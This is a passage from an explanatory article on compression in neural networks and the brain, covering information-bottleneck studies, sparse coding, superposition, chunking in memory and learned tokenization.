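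Clustering doesn't seem to be necessary for generalisation either. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the noisy tanh network with its weights constrained to keep outputs away from the extremes. Compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, test loss started to rise late in training while two layers were still compressing. A single network that generalises this well without compression is enough to refute the claim that compression is necessary, though a difference of one percentage point doesn't show that compression is harmful.

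Goldfeld and colleagues built a small network that compressed with a variant of ReLU, a counterexample to the claim that only functions like tanh can do so. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that fixed bins consistently underestimate compression in ReLU networks, and that bins adapted to the distribution of outputs show more of it. A review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), calls it "problematic, if not futile" to estimate the information between input and layer in a network without noise. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), one later study found consistent compression only in the output layer.

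Most of these findings are probably compatible. Different ways of binning or adding noise detect different degrees of clustering, and none of them measures information that a noiseless network has lost.

### When the network learns its own encoder

The theory also has a gap that better measurement can't close. A network that memorises its training answers can still look well compressed, as in the construction that Yang and colleagues point to. This is because the bit count covers the representation but not the *encoder*, the part of the network that turns an input into that representation.

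Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a guarantee that includes both. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap between performance on training data and on new data is at most about

√((I(X;Z given Y) + I(encoder; training set)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples. I(X;Z given Y) is what the representation keeps about the input beyond the label. In the sofa example it is 2 bits for a representation that keeps everything and zero for one that keeps only the animal. I(encoder; training set) measures how much the encoder depends on the particular examples it was trained on. It is large for a network that memorises, and the description length of the weights limits how large it can be.

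The two terms moved in opposite directions with depth in 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Deeper layers kept less information about the input, but the encoders leading up to them depended more on the training set. The best information measure based on activations alone had a correlation of 0.72 with the generalisation gap in loss, and the best measure that also included the encoder reached 0.85. When Kawaguchi and colleagues compared rankings instead, the improvement was only from 0.85 to 0.86. The encoder term is essential to the proof, but it may add little when comparing ordinary networks that weren't built to exploit its absence.

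The theorem makes compression one way to control the gap, but Kawaguchi and colleagues state that it isn't necessary. This fits the networks that generalised without compressing.

### Compression in language models

Until recently, nearly all of this evidence came from small classifiers. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models. They define X as the text up to the current token and Y as the text that follows, and call I(X;Z) *complexity* and I(Y;Z) *expressivity*.

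A language model can discard much of its input and still be a good lossless compressor, because arithmetic coding needs only the model's probabilities for the next token.

Dividing every neuron's output into bins takes far too much memory in a model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per layer for each token. Conklin and colleagues instead used *soft entropy*, a method from *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It works as follows:

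1. Treat a layer's activations for one token as an arrow, and scale the arrow to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points.
3. Divide the token among the reference points, giving larger shares to those closer to its direction. The shares add up to 1.
4. Average the shares over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for each kind of token separately, such as every occurrence of "cat", and subtract the average of those entropies.

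Suppose there are four reference points instead of 100, and each gets a quarter of the total across all tokens. The entropy is then 2 bits. If each kind of token is split evenly between two points, its entropy is 1 bit, so the activations carry 2 − 1 = 1 bit about which token the model is processing. Conklin and colleagues average this difference over all layers and divide by the largest possible entropy, which puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

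Conklin and colleagues applied the method to OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. They used 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, information about both the input and the output rose early in training, then information about the input slowly fell. In the 7-billion-weight model, the change came as the loss began to level off. They found the same two phases in that model with two other collections of text, and with 50 reference points instead of 100.

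The model with 1 billion weights completed the first phase but not the second. Its measurements oscillated for much of training and drifted away from the line that Conklin and colleagues use to mark optimal compression. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

Other model families make the role of size less clear. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, behaved much like the smallest OLMo2 model. But in the Pythia family, the model with 1.4 billion weights went through both phases, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this may have been too little training for the larger Pythia model, while the smaller one had less to compress. This explanation is plausible,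 but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it by varying size and data separately.

The second phase also wasn't always selective. When the researchers measured information about single tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model lost information about the input but kept information about the output. With sequences of three or four tokens, it lost both. They suggest this happens because the text before a given point and the text after it are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

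### What predicts benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared these measures with average scores on six benchmarks, using 47 models from six families. The correlations compare rankings.

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Models that kept less information about individual tokens tended to score higher on benchmarks. The amount they kept about the next token was not detectably related to their scores by itself, but the ratio of the two amounts was. The ratio was informative even though these measurements used general web text rather than benchmark questions.

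The ratio is still a fairly weak predictor, since a correlation of 0.52 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rankings. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between scores and bits per character, though on different models and tests. How well a model compresses text appears to predict what it can do much better than how compressed its activations are.

*Preference information* measures how well a model's activations separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Conklin and colleagues measured it using prompts with two answers, one of which raters had preferred. It was the best predictor of benchmark scores, but it concerns which information a model keeps rather than how little. The result is also less surprising than it looks because, as the researchers note, the preferred answers were often the more correct ones, and a model that internally separates correct answers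 from incorrect ones should do well on tests.

The two measures also predict different abilities. On a test of following precise instructions, such as word limits, the ratio correlated with scores at only 0.07, while preference information correlated at 0.39. In the Llama family, versions with later training held more preference information than those without it, but the results for Gemma were mixed. Conklin and colleagues think that pretraining does the broad compression and later training adjusts what remains.

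This evidence is all correlational. The researchers also calculated correlations adjusted for the number of weights, but the models differ in their data and training methods too, and models from the same family aren't independent cases. Nobody made a model's activations more compressed and found that its scores improved.

### How optimal is "optimal"?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces models that are "optimally compressed" for predicting text. They measure this by the ratio of expressivity to complexity, which equals 1 when every bit the model keeps about the input is also about the output. In the sofa example, keeping only the animal gives a ratio of 1, and keeping everything gives a ratio of one third.

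That works because each photograph determines its label. Text is less predictable. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y matches it 90% of the time. Keeping all of X takes 1 bit and gives 0.53 bits about Y. No representation can give that much using fewer bits, so this one lies on the true bottleneck curve even though its ratio is 0.53. The highest ratio any representation of this X could reach is 0.64. A ratio of 1 is therefore a looser limit than the true curve, as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't calculate the true curve for models with more than about 50,000 possible tokens.

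A model can also have a high ratio while keeping too little information. A representation with a hundredth of a bit about the animal and nothing about the sofa has a ratio of 1, but it is nearly useless for telling cats from dogs. When a model loses information about both input and output, as the 7-billion-parameter model did with longer sequences, its ratio can still improve.

The short sequences also cause a problem for the rule that expressivity can't exceed complexity. The rule assumes that a representation gets information about the output only through X. But when X is just the current token, the activations also reflect earlier tokens, which help predict the next one, so expressivity could exceed complexity without any error. Longer sequences would reduce this problem, but most are too rare to measure. Even with four tokens the estimates were noisy, and expressivity appeared to exceed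 complexity in some models, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

The estimates are also tiny. The highest complexity for single tokens in any finished model was 0.15, which with 100 reference points is about one bit per layer. A layer with thousands of numbers surely holds more than one bit about the word it is processing. Conklin and colleagues claim only to compare models on the same data, not to measure the true amount. Like bins, the reference points probably detect how tightly activations cluster, in this case by direction.

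Most language models also use *residual connections*, which help preserve information by adding each layer's result to its input instead of replacing the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that these connections tend to inhibit compression, that even late layers contain very rich information, and that training isn't guaranteed to reach an optimal bottleneck.

Late in training, large language models often reorganise their activations so that the directions of those activations carry less information about the current token relative to what they carry about the text that follows. This shift tends to be larger in better models. The evidence does not establish that the resulting compression is optimal.

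### What discarding information saves

Compression doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic the network does. Each layer of the largest OLMo2 model outputs 5,120 numbers per token both before and after the compression phase, and the next layer multiplies them by the same number of weights. Mutual information gives the length of a code that someone could write for the activations. The network never uses that code, so lower mutual information doesn't make the network smaller or faster.

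Compressing a representation may reduce the number of training examples a network needs. In Kawaguchi and colleagues' guarantee, the number of examples needed for a given gap between training and test error grows in proportion to the total number of bits in the representation and the encoder. An earlier conjecture held that each bit removed from the representation would halve the number of examples needed, but it fails when the network learns its own encoder. The proven reduction applies only to the number of examples the theorem requires for its guarantee, and a real network may learn from fewer.

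Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought that compressing in stages also shortens training. Their networks with six hidden layers captured all the relevant information within 400 epochs, while networks with one had not after 10,000. They argued that the time needed to discard information by random wandering grows exponentially with the number of bits. If discarding 12 bits at once takes 2¹², or 4,096, units of time, six layers that discard 2 bits each need only 6 × 2², or 24. The speed-up on this task was real, but their explanation depends on randomness causing the compression, and Saxe and colleagues got the same compression without randomness.

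Discarding information can reduce computation if the representation also gets smaller. *Learn Before Represent* (2026) trains a language model to pass a text through a few special tokens and predict the target from those tokens alone. If 512 tokens of text go into 8 special ones, anything that reads only the special tokens has 1/64 as many to process. The compression has to be strong enough to remove noise without losing information that the task needs. *Reasoning as Compression* applies the bottleneck to the steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Shorter reasoning directly reduces computation because the model has to compute every token it writes.

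In both cases, the designers deliberately trained for a shorter representation. An ordinary network has layers of fixed width and doesn't run faster if part of a layer goes unused. It can use the full width to represent more features than it has neurons.

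## Storing more features than there are neurons

An information bottleneck saves bits by discarding information, but a code can also save bits by keeping nearly everything and encoding it more compactly. Neuroscientists suggested that the senses use codes of this second kind long before anyone looked for such codes in artificial networks.

### Efficient coding in the brain

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode their messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. This is the *efficient coding hypothesis*. He compared the recoding to a newspaper leaving out last night's sunset, which readers already assume happened.

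Neurons signal with brief electrical impulses, so Barlow's code uses few impulses for common inputs and more for rare ones. Suppose two fibres, A and B, enter a relay, two others, X and Y, leave it, and B rarely fires without A.

| Input | How often | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A alone | 10% | 1 | X | 1 |
| A and B | 9% | 2 | Y | 1 |
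| B alone | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average number of impulses falls from 0.29 to 0.21, and the input can still be recovered exactly. The recoding also makes X fire whenever A and B differ, which neither input fibre signals by itself.

An algorithm can find features like this in real images. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) used patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings. The algorithm described each patch as a weighted sum of 192 small patterns. It adjusted the patterns to reduce both the error in the reconstructed patch and a penalty that was higher when activity was spread over many patterns than when it was concentrated in a few. A code with few active units at a time is called *sparse*.

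The two quantities being minimised don't involve edges, but after about 400,000 patches most of the patterns looked like short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. The average entropy of a unit's activity fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, respond to much the same patterns. The result shows that a sparse description of natural images is enough to produce edge detectors. It doesn't prove that the brain minimises the same two quantities, and Olshausen and Field left other properties of simple cells unexplained, such as their sensitivity to the direction of movement.

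Forty years after his proposal, Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, decided that he had been wrong to emphasise compression. The two human optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone probably has about a billion neurons. Processing can't create information about the image, so the extra capacity means more redundancy. Redundancy is high even in the eye. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) found that the cells that send signals out of a salamander's retina collectively represented visual information about ten times over.

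Barlow also argued that tightly compressed codes are bad for learning. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,024 events its own pattern, but each neuron is then active for half of the events. Because no neuron responds to only one event, an animal learning how often an event occurs must rely on neurons that other events also activate, which makes its estimates unreliable. In a simple model he describes, accurate counting takes about as many neurons as there are events, so roughly 1,000 instead of ten.

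He concluded that redundancy is mainly a source of knowledge about the world, and that the brain should make this knowledge explicit instead of just removing the redundancy. Having few neurons active at once still makes sense, partly because impulses use a lot of energy. So the brain may well keep activity low without minimizing the number of neurons it uses.

### More directions than dimensions

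A sparse code can have more units than its input has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) explored this case for the visual cortex in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Most units in such a code are inactive at any given time, and an artificial network may be able to compress the code into a layer with far fewer neurons.

A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, which define an arrow in m-dimensional space. If every feature has its own direction, the layer can store several active features by adding their arrows. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the combined arrow extends along that feature's direction. At most m directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, so at most m features can be stored without affecting each other's readings.

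In m dimensions, far more than m directions can be nearly perpendicular to each other, and their number grows exponentially with m. The *overlap* between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. With 5,120 dimensions, the width of the largest OLMo2 model, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.014, so they are about 89° apart.

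*Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The networks learned to use superposition when the features were sparse.

In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one number. Each feature is on or off, independently of the other. The network can add 1 when the first is on and subtract 1 when the second is on. A ReLU on the number then recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel and both are recovered as off. The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and ignore the other. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the expected squared error is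 p for ignoring a feature and 2p² for storing both, where p is the chance that a feature is on.

| Chance that each feature is on | Error if one is ignored | Error if both are packed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Packing is better whenever each feature is on less than half the time, and much better when features are rare. This advantage depends on the ReLU or a similar nonlinear step. Without one, the best possible reading captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

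### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. The middle column of the table shows the chance that at least two of the five features are active in the same input.

| How often each feature is inactive | Two or more active | What the network stores |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | The two most important, at right angles |
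| 80% of the time | 26% | The four most important, as two opposite pairs |
| 90% of the time | 8% | All five, as a pentagon |

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. These are the same cosines as on the five-hour clock. If every arrow has length 1, the readings before the ReLU are as follows.

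| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting 0.31 from every reading removes the two small positive ones. The subtraction also reduces the correct reading to 0.69, but the network can offset this by making its arrows longer. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is inactive. Subtracting 0.31 makes this error worse by leaving only the reading for feature 2.

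The pentagon works when one feature is active but can fail badly when two are, so it is useful only if features are sparse enough that two are rarely active together. No other arrangement would reduce the total interference, because the squared overlaps in a pentagon add up to 7.5, the lowest possible total for five arrows of length 1 in two dimensions.

In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons as sparsity varied. Elhage and colleagues suspect this geometry is partly specific to their toy model. The trade-off behind it is more general, because any network with fewer dimensions than features must either drop features or accept some interference.

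### Does packing explain why wider models are better?

Language models have more things to represent than dimensions. In the layers considered in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), they have to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens using at most a few thousand numbers. Liu, Liu and Gore asked how much loss this causes and how the loss should change with a model's width.

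They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, but made some features more common than others and changed the weight decay to control the amount of packing. Ordinary weight decay shrank the arrows of rare features to nothing, so the network stored only the common ones. Reversing the weight decay kept every arrow close to length 1, which forced the network to store more features than it had neurons.

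With little packing, the loss came almost entirely from features the network had left out, so it depended on how common those features were. For example, if the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, doubling the width should reduce the loss by only about 29%.

With heavy packing, the loss came from overlaps and was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared overlaps between any direction and m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Interference adds an error proportional to the overlap, and the loss is proportional to the square of that error. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss. The only exception was when frequencies fell off very steeply, which made the loss fall even faster with width.

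Liu and colleagues then tested four families of public language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and used the model's last weight matrix, which turns activations into a score for each token, to find its direction. The mean squared overlaps roughly followed 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with

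loss = C/m^a + a part that does not depend on width,

where C is a constant. The second part is needed because even an infinitely wide model can't predict text perfectly. The theory predicts an exponent a of 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width removes 47% of the width-related loss instead of 50%.

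That is impressively close for a theory with no transformer layers, but it isn't strong evidence that interference causes the loss. The overlaps are weak evidence because random directions would also have a mean squared overlap of about 1/m. The exponent is more informative, but wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from too few layers falls in a similar way. They also mention an older theory in which averaging out noise produces the same inverse relation, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more weights than necessary. Shi and colleagues conclude that the match doesn't identify the mechanism, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how loss changes when someone alters a model's width or the statistics of its features.

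If the theory is right, packing lets a network of a given width do better than it could with one feature per dimension, but improving it further by adding width takes many more weights. In the Chinchilla models, the number of weights grew roughly as the width to the power of 2.5, so doubling the width took nearly six times as many. Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods which encourage superposition could help small models match larger ones. Better internal organisation would then reduce the number of weights needed, but they didn't test this on language models.

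### What packing costs

An attacker can also exploit interference, changing the reading of one important feature by making small changes to many others that overlap with it. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition increased, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

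Packed codes are also hard for people to read. When a network stores more features than it has neurons, many neurons have to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them *polysemantic*. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, because a network can spread two perpendicular features across two neurons even when it has room to give each its own.

Researchers try to separate the features with *dictionary learning*, which looks for a large set of directions so that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. Olshausen and Field solved much the same problem for photographs. The problem is also closely related to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) says that superposition is arguably just compressed sensing and related ideas applied to neural networks.

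Recovering the features a network uses is harder than finding directions that look meaningful. Sparse autoencoders are the networks most often used for this job. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which some sparse autoencoders had directions that could barely move from their random starting values, yet scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

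### Storing features is easier than computing them

A stored feature is useful only if the network can use it in a computation. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of sparse inputs, which normally takes two neurons per input, and found that the network could share neurons between inputs. They suggested that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser networks.

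Shi and colleagues discuss a limit on this compression, proved by Adler and Shavit, for networks that compute many outputs of the form "feature A and feature B are both on". Ignoring constants, storing a million such outputs takes about 20 dimensions, while computing them takes at least about 4,500 neurons. The proof assumes that the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, and that the same design must work for any list of pairs. A network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons. Even 4,500 neurons is far fewer than one per output.

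It is less clear how readily training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 separate functions. A later study traced the network's advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the task, and the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. Trained on a clean version with the usual squared error, a network learned half the functions and ignored the rest. When the researchers penalised large errors more heavily, it learned to share neurons, with each function using five to seven neurons and each neuron contributing to ten to twelve functions. So the ability to store more features than there are neurons doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will teach a network to compute more functions than it has neurons.

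### When interference helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) challenges the standard account, which assumes that features occur independently and treats interference as noise to be minimised. The paper uses networks that had to store which words appeared in pieces of internet text, where words do not occur independently. Words that tended to occur together got directions that reinforced each other, as features 1 and 2 do in the pentagon, where each raises the other's reading to 1.31. The ReLU still suppressed most readings for absent words.

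This arrangement was more common in networks trained with weight decay. It also produced circular patterns and clusters of words with related meanings. Researchers had seen both in real language models but couldn't explain them with the standard account. These findings challenge the idea that interference is only harmful, but not the claim that networks store more features than they have dimensions. They may also complicate the 1/m calculation, which assumes that directions are spread about evenly.

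The result fits Barlow's later view, since the network uses the correlations between words instead of removing them. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of this in their toy networks, which gave correlated features perpendicular directions when there was room and placed them side by side when there wasn't. With even less room, the networks stored only a combination of two correlated features.

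## Grouping inputs into larger units

Superposition packs many features into one layer at once. A system can also shorten a sequence by treating items that often follow one another as a single unit, or *chunk*. For example, a practised reader takes in "the" as one word instead of three letters. Psychologists developed the idea to explain the limits of human memory, and the problem-solving program Soar later extended it from inputs to the steps of a solution.

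### Chunks in human memory

George Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, found that the number of items people can hold in short-term memory varies much less than the number of bits those items carry. People can repeat about nine binary digits (9 bits), about seven decimal digits (23 bits, at 3.3 bits each), and about five words chosen at random from a list of 1,000 (50 bits, at about 10 bits each). If memory were limited to 23 bits, they would remember only two or three of the words.

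People can therefore remember more by packing more into each item. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits, such as 101 as 5 and 000 as 0. The 18 digits 101 000 100 111 001 110 then become 504716, which most people can hold in mind. Smith could repeat 12 of the renamed digits, and so about 36 binary ones. With groups of four or five, he reached only about 40 binary digits, presumably because the names were longer. Most of the 32 possible groups of five, for example, take two decimal digits to name.

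Volunteers who had studied a renaming scheme for only five or ten minutes gained less than expected. Miller thought they lost part of the next group while they were still translating the last one. The shorter code left them less to remember, but translating took effort until it became almost automatic.

These results don't fit a strict view of memory as a store of bits. A store with room for five random words should have room for 50 binary digits, but nobody remembered that many without renaming them. In the colour experiment, by contrast, the estimated number of bits stayed constant while the number of colours rose. Chunking shortens what people have to hold in mind, but the limit it gets around seems to be partly a limit on the number of items.

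Smith formed his groups deliberately, whereas chess players pick up theirs by playing. In 1973, Chase and Simon briefly showed people a chessboard and asked them to rebuild the position from memory. Masters recalled far more pieces than novices when the position came from a real game, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

Small formations, such as a king sheltered behind three pawns, recur in real games, and a chess master can store each one as a unit. Random boards rarely contain them, so the master has to remember the pieces almost one by one, as a novice does. If masters simply had larger memories, they would have done much better on the random boards too. These units help only with positions that have the regularities from which the master learned them.

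### Passing on only the surprises

A neural network can find the structure of a sequence by first learning which parts it can predict. Schmidhuber, in *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, described this method in 1991 and called it *history compression*. It uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward:

1. A lower network learns to predict each input from the earlier ones.
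2. If it predicts an input correctly, it passes nothing on.
3. If it fails, the input goes to a higher network, together with the time at which it occurred.
4. The higher network learns to predict its own next input, which is the lower network's next failure.

The inputs that the lower network failed to predict, together with their times, preserve all the information in the sequence, because a copy of that network can regenerate the inputs it predicted. Without the times, two different sequences could produce the same list of unpredicted inputs.

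Suppose every string starts with a or x, continues with p, q, r, s, and ends with the letter it started with. The lower network has learned the middle letters but can't retain the first letter long enough to predict the last.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x | p | q | r | s | x |
| Lower network's prediction | a or x | p | q | r | s | a or x |
| Passed up | x, step 1 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | x, step 6 |

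The higher network receives only two letters, one directly after the other. The rule that the last letter repeats the first spans five steps in the original string but only one here, so it is much easier to learn. Once the higher network has learned it, only the first letter is unpredictable, and it carries one bit, which equals the entropy of the string.

The simplest design adds a new level whenever the one below stops improving, then freezes the weights of the level below. A second design uses only two networks and is meant to make the higher one unnecessary. It also trains the lower network to predict the higher network's internal state at every step. After step 1, that state contains a record of the x, and it doesn't change until step 6. To predict it, the lower network has to keep the same record through steps 2 to 5, which gives it the information it needs to predict the final x by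 itself.

Schmidhuber tested this on tasks with gaps of 20 steps between related events. Conventional recurrent networks made no progress in more than a million training sequences, while most runs of the two-network system needed fewer than 5,000. The system also used less computation per step, because it traced errors back through only three steps. By the end of training, some units in the lower network had learned to hold information across the whole gap.

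This is one of the more direct cases where a shorter code saves work, but it depends on predictable filler. If p, q, r and s were random letters, they would all go to the higher network and the gap would stay as long as before. The two-network version also hasn't been proven stable, and learning to imitate the higher network could make the lower one forget its earlier predictions. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) points out that nothing encouraged the higher network to adopt states that the lower one could predict. Long short-term memory, a later type of recurrent network, learned such tasks faster and more reliably without a second network.

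A similar idea works in machine translation. In *A Pilot Study of Autocompleting Tokenizers*, Wexler and Hopkins (2026) used a small network to delete easily predicted bytes (a byte encodes one English letter) before a larger network translated the text into French. Deleting almost a third of the bytes barely changed translation quality, which scored 60.3 on a standard scale, compared with 60.4 for the full text. Deleting 44% lowered the score to 59.4 when the gaps were marked and 57.1 when they were not. The difference supports recording where the predictable inputs were. The lower scores also show a limit of the method, because the translator has no copy of the predictor and can't always restore what is missing.

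### Rewarding progress in compression

The history compressor takes whatever data it receives. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed that a system should also choose what to observe, and that its reward should be the number of bits it saves by improving its compressor:

reward = code length of past experience before learning − code length of the same experience after learning.

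The obvious tests are random noise and data the system has already mastered. In this invented example, each recording contains 1,000 binary digits.

| Recording | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Contains a regularity the system can learn | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

A system rewarded for surprise would watch a screen of white noise forever, because noise always takes many bits to encode. If it were rewarded for short codes instead, it would seek out a dark room, where every observation is the same. Rewarding progress in compression avoids both problems, and the reward for a regularity stops once the system has learned it.

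The proposal passes both tests in theory, but a real network can memorise noise if the same recording is repeated often enough. It would then earn a reward for learning nothing useful, unless the code length also included the bits needed to describe the network.

The system also can't determine in advance where it will make progress, so it has to predict this from experience. It saves no storage, because Schmidhuber recommends keeping the entire raw history so that the system can check whether a new compressor handles old experience better.

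### Why language models receive ready-made chunks

Most language models don't choose their own chunks. Developers usually build the tokenizer with *byte-pair encoding*, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. It might merge t and h first, then th and e. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a set size, such as 128,000 tokens. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) relates this kind of merging to models of how people learn chunks.

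The main reason for using tokens is to reduce computation. A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so using four-byte tokens takes roughly a quarter of the work of using single bytes. But as *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) notes, developers have to choose the vocabulary and how to split text in advance. The tokenizer then stays the same however much the network learns, and it groups bytes by how often they occur together, which isn't necessarily what helps the network most.

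Many alternatives read bytes and group them inside the network, but according to *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most still set the boundaries with a hand-written rule. The Byte Latent Transformer, for example, starts a new chunk where a small model is very uncertain about the next byte. This resembles Schmidhuber's idea, except that it adds predictable bytes to a chunk instead of dropping them.

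### A network that learns its own boundaries

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained a network to place the boundaries itself. Their *H-Net* works as follows:

1. A small encoder turns each byte into a list of numbers that also reflects the bytes before it.
2. A router compares each position with the previous one and calculates a boundary score, ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two after a learned adjustment. The score is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A score of at least 0.5 starts a new chunk.
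3. Only the positions that start a chunk go on to the main network, which has most of the weights.
4. H-Net copies the main network's output for each chunk to every byte position until the next boundary and adds back detail from the encoder. A small decoder then predicts the next byte.

Boundaries are hard to train because each one is either present or absent. Training works by slight adjustments, and slightly changing a score usually leaves the boundaries where they were. H-Net therefore blends uncertain chunks with earlier ones. If a chunk's score is 0.6, its output becomes 60% its own and 40% the previous chunk's blended output. Changing the score to 0.61 then changes the predictions a little, so training can adjust the score to reduce the loss. Without this blending, chunk sizes fluctuated severely and the predictions got much worse.

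The training goal also includes a term that pulls the average chunk towards a chosen length, because the network might otherwise keep nearly every byte or discard too many. With a target of six bytes, the chunks averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 of GPT-2's tokenizer. The main network can itself be an H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger ones. In a two-level model, the second level grouped phrases like "the backbone" and "such as".

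Hwang and colleagues compared models trained on the same text with nearly the same computation per byte. The table shows two model sizes, at which the token-based models have 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. Each score is an average percentage across seven tests.

| How the model groups bytes | Bits per byte, smaller | Score, smaller | Bits per byte, larger | Score, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
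| No grouping | 0.859 | 44.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Every six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-2's tokens | 0.756 | 53.3 | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| At spaces | 0.755 | 53.4 | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| Learned, one level | 0.755 | 53.6 | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| Learned, two levels | 0.743 | 55.5 | 0.715 | 58.2 |

The smaller two-level model matched the score of the larger token-based model with about 38% less computation per byte. This does not yet save time, because H-Net could take up to twice as long to train as an ordinary model.

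It is less clear that learning the boundaries caused the improvement. On English, a model with one level of learned boundaries did no better overall than one that cut at spaces, and the learned boundaries were mostly at spaces anyway. The clear gain came with the second level, but the comparison did not include a two-level model with hand-written boundaries. The two-level models also had 14% to 23% more weights than the token-based ones.

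Chinese is a better test because it has no spaces between words. In Chinese, the two-level H-Net scored 66.3% at identifying what pronouns refer to, compared with 62.9% for cutting at space-like bytes and 59.9% for fixed tokens. On code, H-Net used 0.3161 bits per byte, almost the same as the space-like rule at 0.3163, while fixed tokens used 0.3376.

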